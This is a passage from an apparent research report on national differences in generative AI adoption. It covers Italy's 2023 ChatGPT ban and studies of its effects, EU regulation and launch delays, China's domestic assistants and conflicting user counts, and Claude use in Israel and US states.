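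The legal case continued for three more years. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had obeyed the GDPR.

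Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cases against that company. OpenAI had no such office in spring 2023, so any national authority could act, but Ireland's regulator later became the lead authority, as *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains. The Garante would now find it harder to impose a similar ban alone, although the GDPR still allows urgent national measures for up to three months.

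### Programmers' output during the ban

Several studies compare the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days. If output falls by 5% in Italy and rises by 1% in France, for example, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of about 6%. Many of these studies use data from GitHub, which records when people change code in public projects.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software. Their chance of doing so on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. The study found no clear change in broader measures of activity or among users who listed no organisation, and no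 difference in releases after those two days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with a larger study that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared four working days before the ban with four during it. Overall, the ban had no clear effect on whether people did any productive work on a given day. The estimate was a rise of 0.6 percentage points from about 23% (95% range −0.9 to 2.1 points). However, Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests).

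Users with newer accounts did slightly better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10% more likely to record some output, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The researchers suggest that less experienced programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's faulty code, but say ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it, and matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Output, counted as new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and showed no clear change among more experienced ones.

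The longer period does not fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of about 8% in the first week, which includes the days when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect. The two studies also measured output differently. A programmer who made five changes in a day instead of ten would count as equally active in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, but half as productive in the study by Bonabi and colleagues.

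The estimate of 6.4% is probably somewhat too high. Italian output was already falling relative to the comparison group before the ban. Seven and eight weeks before the ban, it was about 6% above its final pre-ban level. These early differences could be due to chance, but compared with only the last four weeks before the ban, the fall is about 4%. The fourth week of the ban, when output was again particularly low, included Italy's 25 April holiday, which France does not share. It fell on a Tuesday, and many Italians probably took the Monday off as well. The researchers adjusted for official working days, but that would not capture the extra leave.

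Programmers could also use other tools. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Bard and Claude were available too, but Bonabi and colleagues correctly point out that neither had launched in the EU. Bonabi and colleagues go too far, however, in claiming that no general-purpose alternative existed, because they overlook Microsoft's Bing Chat.

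### Getting round the block

These results measure output, so they don't show how far AI use fell. Some Italians looked for ways round the block. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the ban. On a scale where the busiest day scores 100, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the whole working week. About 9% more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network for anonymous browsing. These figures don't show how many people reached ChatGPT.

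People can get around a block for years. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) estimated ChatGPT use in scientific papers from words it favoured, such as "delve", and found higher use in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to use ChatGPT, so the restrictions may not have caused the higher use.

The most direct evidence that the Italian ban lowered use comes from financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used measures that detect AI-written text and found less AI use among analysts in Italy during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so a ban may reduce use more at work than at home.

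### A fall in share prices

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and the United Kingdom that had the same industry and similar size and profitability. It treated firms in information and professional services as highly exposed to AI. During the ban, the shares of highly exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than those of less exposed Italian firms, after subtracting the same difference among the matched foreign firms. The Italian market as a whole did not react clearly.

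The researchers checked whether exposed firms react more to bad news about Italy in general. They found no similar gap after the credit-rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country in August 2022.

Even so, a 9% gap is far too large to be explained by the loss of a chatbot for four weeks. If a firm's shares cost 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would lower their value by only about 0.5%. Investors may have feared lasting restrictions, which would fit the finding that prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But Bertomeu and colleagues gave large firms more weight, and the information sector includes telecom companies, so unrelated news about a few large telecom companies could have produced much of the gap.

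### What a short ban can show

The ban shows the effects of suddenly losing a tool that some people already used. Lasting regulation can also affect which products companies launch, what employers buy and whether new users start. A four-week ban may understate the effects of lasting regulation, because people can postpone tasks or use a VPN for a month. It may also overstate them, because people interrupted in the middle of a project lose time that they would not lose once they had settled into another way of working.

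The ban is a poor explanation for low AI use in Italy today. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, about 20% of people in Italy had used generative AI, compared with 33% across the EU. Romania had no such ban, and its share was even lower, at about 18%.

### Products that reach Europe late

Rules can also lower use without banning a product, if companies launch it late or not at all. The European dates for Bard and Claude come from Bonabi and colleagues, and the rest of the table comes from statements by companies and regulators.

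| Product | First public launch | EU launch | Stated reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Claude's website | July 2023 | May 2024 | None in the launch announcement |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Irish regulator's request to delay training on Europeans' public posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms |
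| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Need to comply with European rules |

Meta also announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, two of its open-weight model families, bar people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions directly. This mainly affects developers, because the licences still let Europeans use products that others build with the models.

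Companies that want lighter regulation have an interest in blaming it for delays. In two of these cases, though, Ireland's privacy regulator confirmed its role, saying it needed more information from Google and had asked Meta to wait. The stated reasons for the delays mostly concern privacy and competition law, and few of the AI Act's rules applied at the time. Delays also occur outside the EU. Canadians waited for Bard until February 2024, seven months longer than people in the EU.

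Late launches probably had only a small effect on the number of AI users, because ChatGPT was available almost throughout. Even if every assistant had reached a country three months late, and use there had then grown as it did elsewhere, the country would have been only about 1.3 percentage points behind. That is how much AI use in the Global North rose between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Microsoft's figures.

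The delays matter more for measures based on one company's product. When Anthropic drew its August 2025 sample, Americans had been able to use Claude's website for 25 months and the French for 15. This may be one reason Claude use per person was so much higher in the United States than in France.

### The AI Act and ordinary use

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. Somebody who asks an assistant to draft a private letter has no duties under the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and judging credit among the high-risk uses, which carry stricter requirements. An employer can therefore use an assistant to write a job advertisement without meeting these requirements, but must meet them when using it to rank the applicants. The Act also bans some uses, such as recognising emotions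 at work and in schools.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final vote was on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026), and the changes took effect on 27 July. The main change gives companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October, with the earlier deadlines added for comparison.

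| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, and a duty on companies concerning their staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on disclosing AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and exams (previously 2 August 2026) |
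| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

Companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). This rule applies to the companies and should hardly affect how people use an assistant.

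The duty on staff knowledge applies to more workplaces. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the revised duty as an obligation of means, so employers must make an effort but need not guarantee the result. The duty could even raise AI use if employers respond by teaching staff to use assistants.

The high-risk rules cost more to follow. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The lower figure is about the price of 100 subscriptions at €20 a month for a year. Such a cost could stop a small firm from using AI to sort job applications. It would not affect a firm that only wants help with emails, unless the firm mistakenly thought the high-risk rules applied to that use.

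Privacy law may create more doubt in everyday work. A clerk who pastes a customer's complaint into ChatGPT may be sending personal data to another company, and the GDPR requires the employer to have a legal basis for that. A manager who is unsure of the rules may find it easiest to forbid assistants. This would fit the Danish finding that non-users often cite employers' restrictions, but employers also restrict AI because they fear errors or want to protect trade secrets.

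### The same law, very different use

EU members share the GDPR and the AI Act, so these rules alone cannot explain why AI use differs so much between them. In 2025, Eurostat found that about 48% of people in Denmark used generative AI, compared with 18% in Romania. The gap between the two countries' firms was proportionally even wider.

Common EU rules could still contribute to differences in use between member countries. National authorities enforce much of the law, and some act more readily than others, as Italy's Garante did in 2023. The same compliance cost is also a heavier burden for a small firm than for a large one, so a common rule could lower use more in a country where many people work for small firms.

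EU law could also lower AI use in all member countries, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect. Ireland and France ranked third and fourth in the world for AI use in Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, well above the United States. Bick and colleagues found that Swedish workers use AI about as much as similar Americans, while British workers use it less. The AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, so it cannot directly explain the lower British use. The British comparison is weak evidence about the effect of privacy law, because the United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Swedish workers might also have used AI more under lighter rules.

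Timing is another reason to doubt that the AI Act caused the gap between Europe and the United States. The gap in workers' use was already wide in spring 2025, when only the Act's first bans and its requirement on staff knowledge of AI applied. Firms may have held back because they expected stricter rules, but that would better explain a delay in regulated uses such as recruitment than in writing and research.

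A stronger test will be possible when the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. The rules cover recruitment but largely exclude marketing, so researchers could compare the growth of AI in the two fields, both in the EU and in nearby countries outside it. If AI grew more slowly in recruitment than in marketing only in the EU, the rules would be the likely cause.

### Legal obstacles and the case for clear rules

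Firms reported legal obstacles to adopting AI a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Ipsos surveyed 9,640 European firms for the Commission in early 2020, and 57% named difficulty hiring people with the right skills as an obstacle, while 52% named the cost of adoption. Fewer named liability for damage (33%) or regulatory obstacles (29%). Legal and privacy concerns also appear among the obstacles in the more recent OECD work.

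Such answers do not show how much use would rise if the obstacle disappeared. Legal worries can be most common among the heaviest users, because a firm that already uses AI may have spent months with lawyers, while one that has never considered it may have no opinion about the law. Surveys that question only non-users leave out firms that had the same worries and adopted AI anyway.

Clear rules might also increase use. The European Commission says that the Act lets Europeans trust AI. The Council argues, in a statement published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, that greater legal certainty will help innovation. A hospital or bank may well buy a product more readily if it knows what the law requires and can see that the seller has complied. But neither the Commission nor the Council offers evidence that the Act has raised use.

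The law is not yet clear enough to test this argument properly. The Act presumes that a high-risk system meets its requirements if it follows official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of them, according to the European Parliament. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the 2026 amendments more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay postpones firms' costs, but until the remaining standards appear, a firm that wants to sort job applications with AI must work out for itself what the law will require.

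## China: foreign assistants blocked, domestic ones in their place

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks, but it has never been officially available in mainland China, because OpenAI does not offer it there and the government blocks it. If high AI use depended on the leading foreign assistants, China should have few users. Microsoft's figures put China slightly below the world average in early 2026, which seems to fit, but official Chinese surveys find several times as many users as Microsoft does.

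### Restrictions on both sides

China's main rules on AI assistants, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, wherever it is based, but exempt organisations that use AI only internally. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include all general chatbots, must assess the security of those services and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can tell network operators to block foreign services that break the rules.

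Registered services must also keep to political limits. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites research that found that the country's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from the Communist Party's version of events as a security risk. HRIC tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got no direct answers about Xi Jinping, the party or the events of 4 June 1989. An American company would have to impose similar limits to register.

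American companies also restrict access from China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each list the places where their assistants are available, and none of the lists includes mainland China. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking software in China that sent requests directly to its models. Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by firms in unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data with the intelligence services. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, can no longer buy Claude. This matters to the firm's programmers but hardly affects the number of AI users in China, where Claude was already unavailable.

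Some people get around both barriers with a VPN and a foreign phone number. HRIC (2026) describes growing restrictions on VPNs in its June report and says that fewer people get past China's national firewall than many advocates had hoped.

Hong Kong could help separate the effects of the two barriers, because the national firewall does not apply there but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their assistants in the city. However, Microsoft publishes no separate figure for Hong Kong.

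### The domestic assistants

Chinese companies offer their own assistants in place of the foreign ones. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the public at the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, and many others followed. Market-research firm QuestMobile estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 ByteDance's Doubao app had about 172 million monthly users, DeepSeek 145 million and Tencent's Yuanbao 33 million. Alibaba relaunched its Qwen app in November 2025 and reported more than 100 million monthly users two months later. Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen all have free versions, so price stops few people from trying them.

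The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the strongest Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the strongest American ones since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. Such a gap makes little difference to someone who wants help with a letter or a school exercise, but it can matter a lot to a programmer.

Chinese sources sometimes suggest that the gap has closed. 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), a state broadcaster's summary of an official report, reports that the six most-used models on a major global ranking were all Chinese. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one account. The ranking is poor evidence of quality because developers there often choose a model for its low price,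 and large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic usually buy from those companies directly.

### Did DeepSeek have 89% of the market?

Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek held 89% of the Chinese market in late 2025. QuestMobile's figures make this hard to believe, at least for phones. By its figures, Doubao had 172 million users and DeepSeek 145 million, so DeepSeek would have reached at most 84% of the people who used an assistant app, even if every DeepSeek user also used Doubao. If nobody used more than one of the three apps, DeepSeek's share of their users was about 41%.

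The 89% could still be right for visits from Windows computers to the 19 services that Microsoft counts. Our World in Data's title for Microsoft's data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), makes this limitation clear. But if the 89% is right in this narrow sense, Microsoft's data largely misses Doubao, and therefore probably many Chinese AI users.

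DeepSeek's models reach more people than its own app does, because Tencent and Baidu built them into their products in early 2025. Someone who uses a DeepSeek model in the Yuanbao app is Tencent's customer, so a company's market share can differ a lot from its models' share of use.

In a survey by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that counts internet users, more than 90% of users said they prefer domestic models, according to China Daily (2025). This suggests that Chinese companies dominate the market, but doesn't show which company leads it.

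### Two counts of Chinese AI users

CNNIC also counts generative AI users, and the table compares its figures with Microsoft's. The CNNIC figures come from its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), The Star's *China's generative AI users double to 515 million* (2025) and 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026). The last column multiplies Microsoft's percentages by China's working-age population of roughly 975 million.

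| Period | CNNIC: users | CNNIC: share of whole population | Microsoft: share of people aged 15 to 64 | Microsoft: implied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% | | |
| First half of 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 15.4% | 150 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 16.3% | 159 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | | | 16.4% | 160 million |
| First half of 2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% | | |

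The TechNode news report *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) gives the 36.5% as a share of internet users, but it is a share of the whole population. The news report *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿* (欧阳, 2026) covers another official publication that still put the number of users at "over 600 million" in November 2026, probably using the December 2025 count.

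CNNIC's percentages cannot be compared directly with Microsoft's, because CNNIC counts users from the age of six and divides by the whole population, while Microsoft divides by the population aged 15 to 64. CNNIC's report allows a rough conversion. About 31 million of the 602 million AI users were 60 or older, and CNNIC's age groups suggest that China had about 125 million internet users under 15. If all of those children used AI, subtracting both groups would leave about 446 million users, or 46% of the working-age population. If nearly all 602 million users were aged 15 to 64, the share would be 62%. The converted figure is therefore between 46% and 62%, about three to four times Microsoft's 16.3%.

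### Why the counts differ

Phones are probably the main reason. CNNIC reports that 99.6% of Chinese internet users go online by phone, 32.5% by desktop computer and 31.2% by laptop. Microsoft infers phone use from web traffic, which probably understates it in China, where much phone use takes place inside apps such as WeChat.

This error alone could be large enough. If phones and computers carried equal web traffic, Microsoft's 16.3% would mean that about 8.5% of people used AI on a computer and 8.5% on a phone. If 45% actually used it on a phone, the same formula would give a total of about 50%.

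CNNIC may also define use more broadly. In its 2026 survey, 76% of AI users said they asked AI questions and 47.8% said they used it to process pictures or video. Its count may include people who only retouch photographs with AI, which few would call using an assistant. But the 76% who ask questions would amount to more than 530 million people, over three times Microsoft's total.

Survey error could affect the count too. CNNIC has traditionally relied on telephone interviews, and people may say they use a fashionable technology they have barely tried. 王 calls the figure of 700 million an estimate. CNNIC also belongs to a state that wants to show rapid progress in AI, which is a reason to check its count against other data.

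The time people spend in AI apps offers such a check. CNNIC reports that people spent 510 million more hours in generative AI apps in December 2025 than a year earlier, an increase of 176.7%, which puts the total at about 800 million hours. That is 80 minutes each in the month for CNNIC's 602 million users, or five hours each for Microsoft's 159 million. South Koreans averaged 110 minutes in the ChatGPT app in October 2025, and at that rate about 435 million people would use 800 million hours. People in China may spend more or less time in AI apps than South Koreans do, but 80 minutes is much closer to the Korean average than five hours is.

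Doubao's app alone had more users in late 2025 than Microsoft's figure implies for all assistants together. Microsoft also found that use in China rose by only 0.1 percentage points in early 2026, the smallest gain of any economy in its table, although Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were giving away billions of yuan in cash and vouchers that February to attract people to their assistants. The true number of users is probably much closer to CNNIC's count than to Microsoft's, even if many of them open an assistant only occasionally.

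The number of tokens that Chinese models process can't show how much people use AI assistants. 欧阳 reports a total of 140 trillion tokens a day, or more than 200,000 for each of 600 million users. People don't read that much in a day, so most of the tokens must come from software that calls the models automatically or from long documents and code.

### What this changes in comparisons between countries

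Microsoft estimates AI use in late 2025 at just over 16% in both China and Romania. Surveys show a large difference, with CNNIC reporting 42.8% for China and Eurostat's 2025 survey about 18% for Romania. The survey questions differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

The estimate for China also affects the worldwide figures, because nearly one in five of the world's working-age people live there. If 46% of working-age people in China used AI in late 2025, and Microsoft's other figures are right, average use in the Global South would rise from 14.1% to about 21%, and the gap with the North would shrink from 10.6 percentage points to about four. This is only an illustration, because surveys might also give higher figures for other countries, including rich ones. But a large part of the reported gap between North and South depends on this one very uncertain estimate.

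Exclusion from American assistants has therefore probably not kept AI use in China low. It has a clearer effect on the quality of the models people use, which adoption figures don't measure. A Chinese programmer may have to work with a model several months behind, and everybody who uses a registered assistant gets restricted answers on politics.

### Registration and the "AI Plus" plan

The Chinese government both restricts and promotes AI. The number of registered AI services rose from 346 in March 2025 (China Daily, *China's records growth in internet users and AI technology*, 2025) to 538 in August and 748 at the end of the year (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2026). Many companies can therefore get through the registration process, but these figures don't measure use, since a registered service may have hardly any users.

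The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It does not explain how to calculate that rate. A phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never used the assistant. CNNIC's figure of over 50% counts people who use generative AI, so it doesn't measure progress towards the target.

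Judging by the dates, the plan explains little of the rise in use. CNNIC's count grew by 266 million in the first half of 2025, before the plan existed, then by 87 million in the second half and about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The fastest growth coincided with DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, when other companies rushed to add AI to apps that people already had. Some of those people may have been counted as users without installing anything.

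The plan may matter more to firms. 央视新闻 reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI by June 2026, but gives no earlier figure. Researchers could estimate the plan's effect by comparing industries or provinces that received support early with similar ones that received it later.

Blocking foreign competitors may have helped Chinese assistants more than any plan did. In South Korea, where ChatGPT was freely available, it gained users while domestic assistants lost them. Chinese companies had more than a billion internet users largely to themselves. The block could explain why domestic assistants lead in China, but it did not necessarily raise total use, which might have been just as high or higher if ChatGPT had also been available.

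### Iran and Russia

The same American services are unavailable in Iran, which has no developers comparable to China's. American sanctions restrict what companies can offer there, and the government filters much of the foreign internet. Microsoft nevertheless estimates that 12.6% of working-age Iranians used AI in early 2026, almost the same as in neighbouring Iraq (12.5%), where people can use ChatGPT and Claude. The rate in Turkey was higher, at 17.4%. Microsoft names Iran among the countries where DeepSeek is strongest, so this Chinese assistant may have partly replaced the American ones. Many Iranians also use VPNs.

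But the Iranian estimate is hard to trust. It rose by 1.9 percentage points in early 2026, although the government cut most people off from the global internet for weeks starting on 8 January. If the few who stayed connected were unusually likely to use AI, Microsoft's estimate could have risen while the real number of users fell.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their assistants in Russia either. The Russian companies Yandex and Sber have their own, but with far less money and computing power than the largest Chinese companies. Microsoft estimates AI use in early 2026 at 9.5% in Russia and 15.9% in Kazakhstan, where ChatGPT is available, many people speak Russian and incomes are fairly similar. This fits the idea that lack of access to foreign assistants lowers use where domestic ones are weaker.

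But Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in 2022, and its method could miss Russians who talk to Yandex's assistant, Alice, on a phone or smart speaker, just as it seems to miss Doubao's users. Surveying people in Russia and Kazakhstan with the same questions would be a fairer test.

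## Israel and the United States: closeness to AI research centres

People in China, Iran and Russia have trouble accessing American assistants, while many people in Israel and the United States work alongside the companies that make them. These ties may raise use, because people with friends or colleagues in the industry may try new tools sooner and learn from others what they are good for. Closeness here depends more on contacts than on distance. Tel Aviv is far from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have research centres in Israel.

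### Israel's heavy use of Claude

Israel had the highest Claude use per person in the world in August 2025, with an AUI of 7.0. It ranked only 12th in the share of people who used any AI in the first half of that year. The first column of the table comes from Anthropic and the second from Microsoft. The last column divides the first by the second, which gives a rough indication of Claude use per AI user.

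| Country | AUI, August 2025 | AI user share, first half of 2025 | Claude use per AI user (United States = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| Singapore | 4.6 | 58.6% | 0.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 | 34.5% | 0.9 |
| New Zealand | 4.1 | 37.6% | 0.8 |
| South Korea | 3.7 | 25.9% | 1.0 |
| United States | 3.6 | 26.3% | 1.0 |
| France | 1.9 | 40.9% | 0.3 |

Israel stands out in the last column, and the United States does much better there than in the share of people who use AI. Both results fit the idea that closeness to AI research centres leads to heavy use of products like Claude. Australia and New Zealand fit it less well. They are far from the main laboratories and build none of the leading models, yet they used Claude more per person than the United States did. Earlier access can't explain their higher use, because Americans could use Claude's website from the day it opened.

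Israel's lead was also short-lived. Appel and colleagues put its AUI at 4.9 in November 2025, 30% lower than three months earlier, and by mid-2026 Australia had passed it. The August sample of a million conversations included roughly 11,000 from Israel, so chance can explain very little of the fall. Israel's ties to AI companies can't have weakened that much in three months either. Students elsewhere may have gone back to their courses, which would lower Israel's score even if no Israeli used Claude less.

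### The country that builds the models

The United States fits this explanation least well. Its companies build most of the leading models, but it ranked 24th in the share of people using AI in late 2025 and 21st in early 2026. It was still 21st in the second quarter, according to IT之家. Israel ranked 13th in early 2026, with 38.1% of people using AI. Microsoft concludes that leading in innovation and infrastructure is not enough by itself to produce broad use.

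The low American rank may be partly an error, since surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe. But even those surveys don't show as large a lead as one might expect in the home of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* attributes part of the paradox to lower use in rural areas. In early 2026, 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties used AI, compared with 16.2% in rural ones. Few Americans live in rural counties, so the gap lowers the national figure only slightly. If the whole country had used AI at the metropolitan rate, the figure would have been 1.6 points higher and the United States would have ranked 19th instead of 21st. This calculation makes no similar adjustment for other countries, which also have rural areas.

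### Comparing American states

American states are better than countries for testing whether closeness to AI laboratories matters, because they share a national government, a main language and access to the same assistants. If closeness mattered most, California should have the highest rate of use.

In August 2025, California ranked third for Claude use on the American version of the AUI, behind the District of Columbia, which scored 3.82, and Utah. Coding was especially common in California, while people in Washington, DC used Claude unusually often to edit documents and look for information. Anthropic's best guess was that local economic differences explain most of the pattern. Utah's result is less reliable because some of its traffic looked like coordinated abuse.

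The table compares four states' use of Claude and of any AI. The figures for any AI are Microsoft's estimates, as reported in Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

| State | AUI within the United States, August 2025 | AI user share, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 3.8 | 35.7% |
| California | 2.1 | 34.1% |
| New York | 1.6 | 32.9% |
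| Virginia | 1.6 | 34.7% |

Utah's Claude use per person was 2.4 times New York's, but the share of people who used AI was only 1.1 times as high. Maryland had the highest share of the fifty states, at 36.3%, and Texas was also slightly ahead of California. Gaps of one or two percentage points are too small to rank states reliably. Still, living in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, seems to make little difference to whether people use AI at all.

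The same is true of cities. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, Washington came first with almost 40%, ahead of San Francisco. Pittsburgh came last with just over 25%, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), even though it is home to Carnegie Mellon University, one of the world's leading centres of AI research.

Universities seem to raise AI use, but probably because of their students rather than their research. The counties with the highest use are Williamsburg (73.2%) and Harrisonburg (67.5%) in Virginia and Madison County (67.2%) in Idaho. All three are college towns, and none is known for AI research. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 of the 15 highest-use counties were in the top 5% for the share of residents aged 18 to 24.

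Part of this link comes from the method. For counties with little data, the researchers estimate AI use from neighbouring counties, the state, residents' ages and how urban the county is, so the estimate for a small county full of students will be high almost automatically. They also ran a check on 1,602 counties with plenty of data. They removed each state in turn and predicted use in its counties from age and urbanisation alone, using the relationships found in the rest of the country. After the same adjustments for devices and internet access, these predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates, although the shared adjustments make the match look somewhat better than it is. The predictions contained no information about laboratories or technology firms, so closeness to them can explain only a limited amount beyond age and urbanisation.

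### Counting the technical workers

Places close to AI research also have many programmers, who would use AI heavily wherever they lived. Testing whether closeness itself adds to AI use therefore requires comparing places with the same number of programmers.

In November 2025, the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation in Claude use between US states. Anthropic reports that each 1% increase in that share goes with 0.36% more use per person. Taken literally, this is a weak relationship, since a state with twice the share would have only 1.3 times the use (2^0.36). Computing jobs range from just over 1% of employment in some states to about 7% in the District of Columbia, so use would differ only about twofold between the extremes. Actual use differs much more, since the top fifth of states averaged twice the use of the average state.

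The two findings are consistent if Anthropic meant percentage points. A state where 5% of workers have computing jobs would then have about 40% more use than a state where 4% do.

On that reading, two extra percentage points of computing workers would be enough to produce Israel's lead over the United States in August. About 3.5% of American workers have computing jobs. Israel's high-tech sector employs more than a tenth of the country's employees, and about half of those work in research and development. Israel may well have the two extra points, in which case closeness would explain none of its lead. This calculation is rough, because the job categories differ and a relationship between American states may not hold in Israel. If the literal figure of 0.36% is right, Israel would need about six times the American share of computing workers to produce its lead, and most of the lead would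 have another cause.

California offers some evidence that closeness matters. It has a smaller share of computing workers than Virginia, roughly 4% against 6%, but its Claude use per person was about a third higher in August. Californian programmers may have picked up Claude from friends at AI companies. Or their employers may have been freer to let them use it, since many programmers in Virginia work for federal agencies and defence contractors with strict security rules. But the share of people using any AI is about the same in Virginia as in California, or slightly higher.

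Claude use also tends to be higher in states whose overall mix of occupations resembles the mix of tasks people bring to it. Misra and colleagues found a similar pattern for AI in general. Among counties with similar incomes, ages and urbanisation, those with more employment in professional services, information, finance and health care had more AI users, while those with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining had fewer. The researchers warn that these links are not evidence of cause.

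Claude use rises more steeply with income across US states than across countries. A state with 10% higher GDP per person has about 19% more use (1.1^1.8), compared with 7% for a country. But income explains less of the variation between states than between countries. This would be expected if use is higher in rich states mainly because of the jobs there, since a state can be rich from oil without having many programmers.

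Comparing places with equal numbers of technical workers may hide part of the effect of closeness to research centres, because the centres train and attract such workers. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* that firms with a history of hiring from universities strong in AI research later hired more AI specialists. Those firms benefited from closeness through the people they employed. A government that wanted the same benefit would need such workers, and a nearby laboratory would help mostly by supplying them.

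### How technologies spread from where they begin

Evidence from older technologies suggests that closeness gives people a head start. In *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology*, Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg (2012) studied 20 technologies in 161 countries over 140 years. They found that countries far from the leading adopters took up new technologies more slowly, but the effect of distance faded with time.

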